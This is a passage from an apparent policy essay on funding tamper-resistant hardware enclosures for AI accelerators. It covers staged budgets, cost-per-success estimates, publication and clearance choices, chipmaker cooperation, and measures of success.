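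Some evidence suggests that funders can manage projects this way. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, studied ARPA-E's internal records and found that staff often changed projects' budgets and timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that staff had cut produced fewer short-term results than others that ended up a similar size, probably because staff were cutting weaker projects, though the disruption may also have reduced results.

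### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes the next stage can start immediately, but British funders often need new approval first. The second phase of Innovate UK's *Funding competition AI Champions* depends on the results of the first, approval from the technology department and the Treasury, and a separate competition. In *Funding competition Frontier AI Discovery*, Innovate UK offers at least £2.5 million for the first phase and plans at least £50 million for the second, which also needs approval. During the wait, engineers may leave the team and chipmakers may change the accelerator.

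The funder could save time by starting the prototype alongside the feasibility study. Its expected cost would rise by £7.5 million, to £17.75 million. Since only 15% of projects succeed, this adds £50 million to the cost of each success. If starting early brings the enclosure forward by a year, the funder has to decide whether that year is worth £50 million. A cheaper option is to approve every stage at the start and include a break clause, as Innovate UK did in its CHERI contracts.

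Early tests can also reject good designs. If the feasibility study wrongly rejected one in five workable designs, stopping early would cost £68 million per success, still less than the roughly £107 million per success from spending the full £20 million every time. Stopping early would become the worse choice only if the study rejected almost half of all workable designs.

A false pass in the final test is more serious. At £1,500 a day, £3 million buys 2,000 days of a specialist's time, or about nine years. An SL4 operation on RAND's scale takes about 11 times as much work, so some enclosures that pass will still be vulnerable. If a capable state could break a third of those that pass, the chance of getting a sound enclosure would fall to 10% and the cost of each sound one would rise to about £103 million.

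The funder may also want more than a 15% chance of success. Five teams with independent ideas would have a 56% chance of at least one success, at an expected cost of £51 million. But if all five relied on the same kind of mesh and an attacker learned to cut through it, they would all fail. Clancy and colleagues warn that funding several teams reduces risk only if their methods can fail for different reasons. The funder should therefore pay for different designs, even if the second-best mesh scores higher than the best design without one.

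After a successful test, the costs of factory production, certification and purchase remain. A funder would need to calculate separately how large an order would repay a manufacturer.

### How much to publish

Publishing a design lets outside experts check it, but may also show an attacker where the sensors are. Petrie and Aarne say that makers of secure hardware commonly rely on secrecy because attackers have a greater advantage against hardware than against cryptography. An attacker who knows the layout of a mesh may be able to drill between its wires, whereas a good encryption method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works.

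How open the design should be depends on who has to trust the enclosure. If it only protects Britain's own models, the government can keep the design secret and let a few cleared experts inspect it. If it also supports an agreement between rival states, each state needs to know that the enclosure contains no backdoor. Petrie and Aarne therefore want their system to be open to outside inspection, even though this makes it easier to attack.

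For an ordinary commercial enclosure, the funder could publish the security requirements, cooling results, costs and false-alarm rate. It could withhold the exact sensor layout and the details of any successful attack until operators had replaced the vulnerable parts. The grant agreement should set these terms, because a university may refuse to let a funder block publication later, and a doctoral student may need the results for a thesis.

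### Who is allowed to do the work

Clancy and colleagues say that security restrictions favour government laboratories, joint ventures with them, and contracts with carefully vetted companies. These arrangements can protect secret methods, but they exclude capable people. Suppose 20 teams could design the enclosure and only four have clearance. If each team is equally likely to have the best idea, there is an 80% chance that the best idea belongs to a team that can't apply.

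Most of the enclosure project can avoid this problem. Work on cooling, sensors and early prototypes doesn't require state secrets, so the funder could open it to universities, start-ups and foreign specialists. Only the final attacks would need a cleared team. The funder should start clearing one or two engineers in each design team during the feasibility study, so that designers can learn why an enclosure failed. Waiting until the final test could delay urgent design work by months.

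### Getting the chipmaker's help

Extra money can't always replace the chipmaker's cooperation. Accelerator designs are usually secret, and many devices accept only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne say that help from accelerator designers could greatly speed up their proposed research. In its call for information on secure AI infrastructure, the UK government asked whether each proposal depended on chip or firmware support from suppliers.

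A chipmaker can also make a large improvement by itself. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts the data on every connection between them. An outside team could not have made that change without NVIDIA, even with a large grant.

Suppose half of successful enclosures reach data centres if a chipmaker cooperates, but only one in ten do otherwise. At £68 million per success, each one that reaches data centres costs about £137 million with the chipmaker's help and £683 million without it. The funder should therefore ask the chipmaker for a firm commitment, not just a general letter of support, before paying for the £15 million prototype. The chipmaker should promise engineering drawings, sample accelerators and signed firmware, and say whether its warranty would cover a sealed machine.

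The government could offer the chipmaker test results, a share of the rights or a possible order in return for its cooperation. If the chipmaker still refuses, the funder could switch to parts that others control. Amazon, for example, puts its own network cards in NVIDIA racks. GUARD sources commercial GPUs from NVIDIA, while Northrop Grumman leads the design.

### What to measure

The funder should choose its measures of success before it knows which ones will make the project look good. Digital Security by Design could report hundreds of jobs and papers without having a commercial chip on the market. The measures below, with illustrative targets, would be more useful for the enclosure.

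| Measure | What to record | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Time and equipment needed to extract a key from the first device, and from each later one | No success in 2,000 specialist-days |
| False alarms | Alarms with no attack, during normal work and repairs | Fewer than one per device every 1,000 years |
| Burden on the operator | Added cost, lost speed and repair time | Total cost up by less than 2% |
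| Use | Accelerators running in enclosures that customers bought without a subsidy | 10,000 within five years |

The cost of attacking each device after the first matters because a state trying to evade an agreement may have to tamper with thousands of accelerators, whereas a thief may need only one copy of the weights. Petrie and Aarne say this cost is hard to estimate even for the best existing enclosures. An attack test could provide a first estimate if, after breaking one device, the team recorded how long it took to break the next five.

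The size of a data centre justifies the strict false-alarm target. If each device gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have about 100 a year. If each alarm destroyed a $40,000 accelerator, the operator would lose $4 million a year.

As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that extra cost would be a serious burden at 1% to 2% in normal conditions, 5% if regulations required the protection, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it. A funder that expects no regulation should therefore stop a design that would add 10% to the cost of a server, even if nobody can break it.

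To measure use, the funder has to track the project after the last payment. It could require reports after two and five years and give each prototype a reference number that is repeated in any later contract, which would avoid the gaps that GAO found in the Pentagon's records. It should also keep a list of the teams that narrowly missed an award, to check later whether they built something similar without public money.

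A failed project can still be valuable if the next team learns from it. Without a record of the failure, another government may spend £2 million testing a mesh that has already been shown to melt. The funder should therefore hold back a small final payment until the team has explained what failed, under what conditions, and what it would try next. If the explanation would help attackers, the funder can share it privately.
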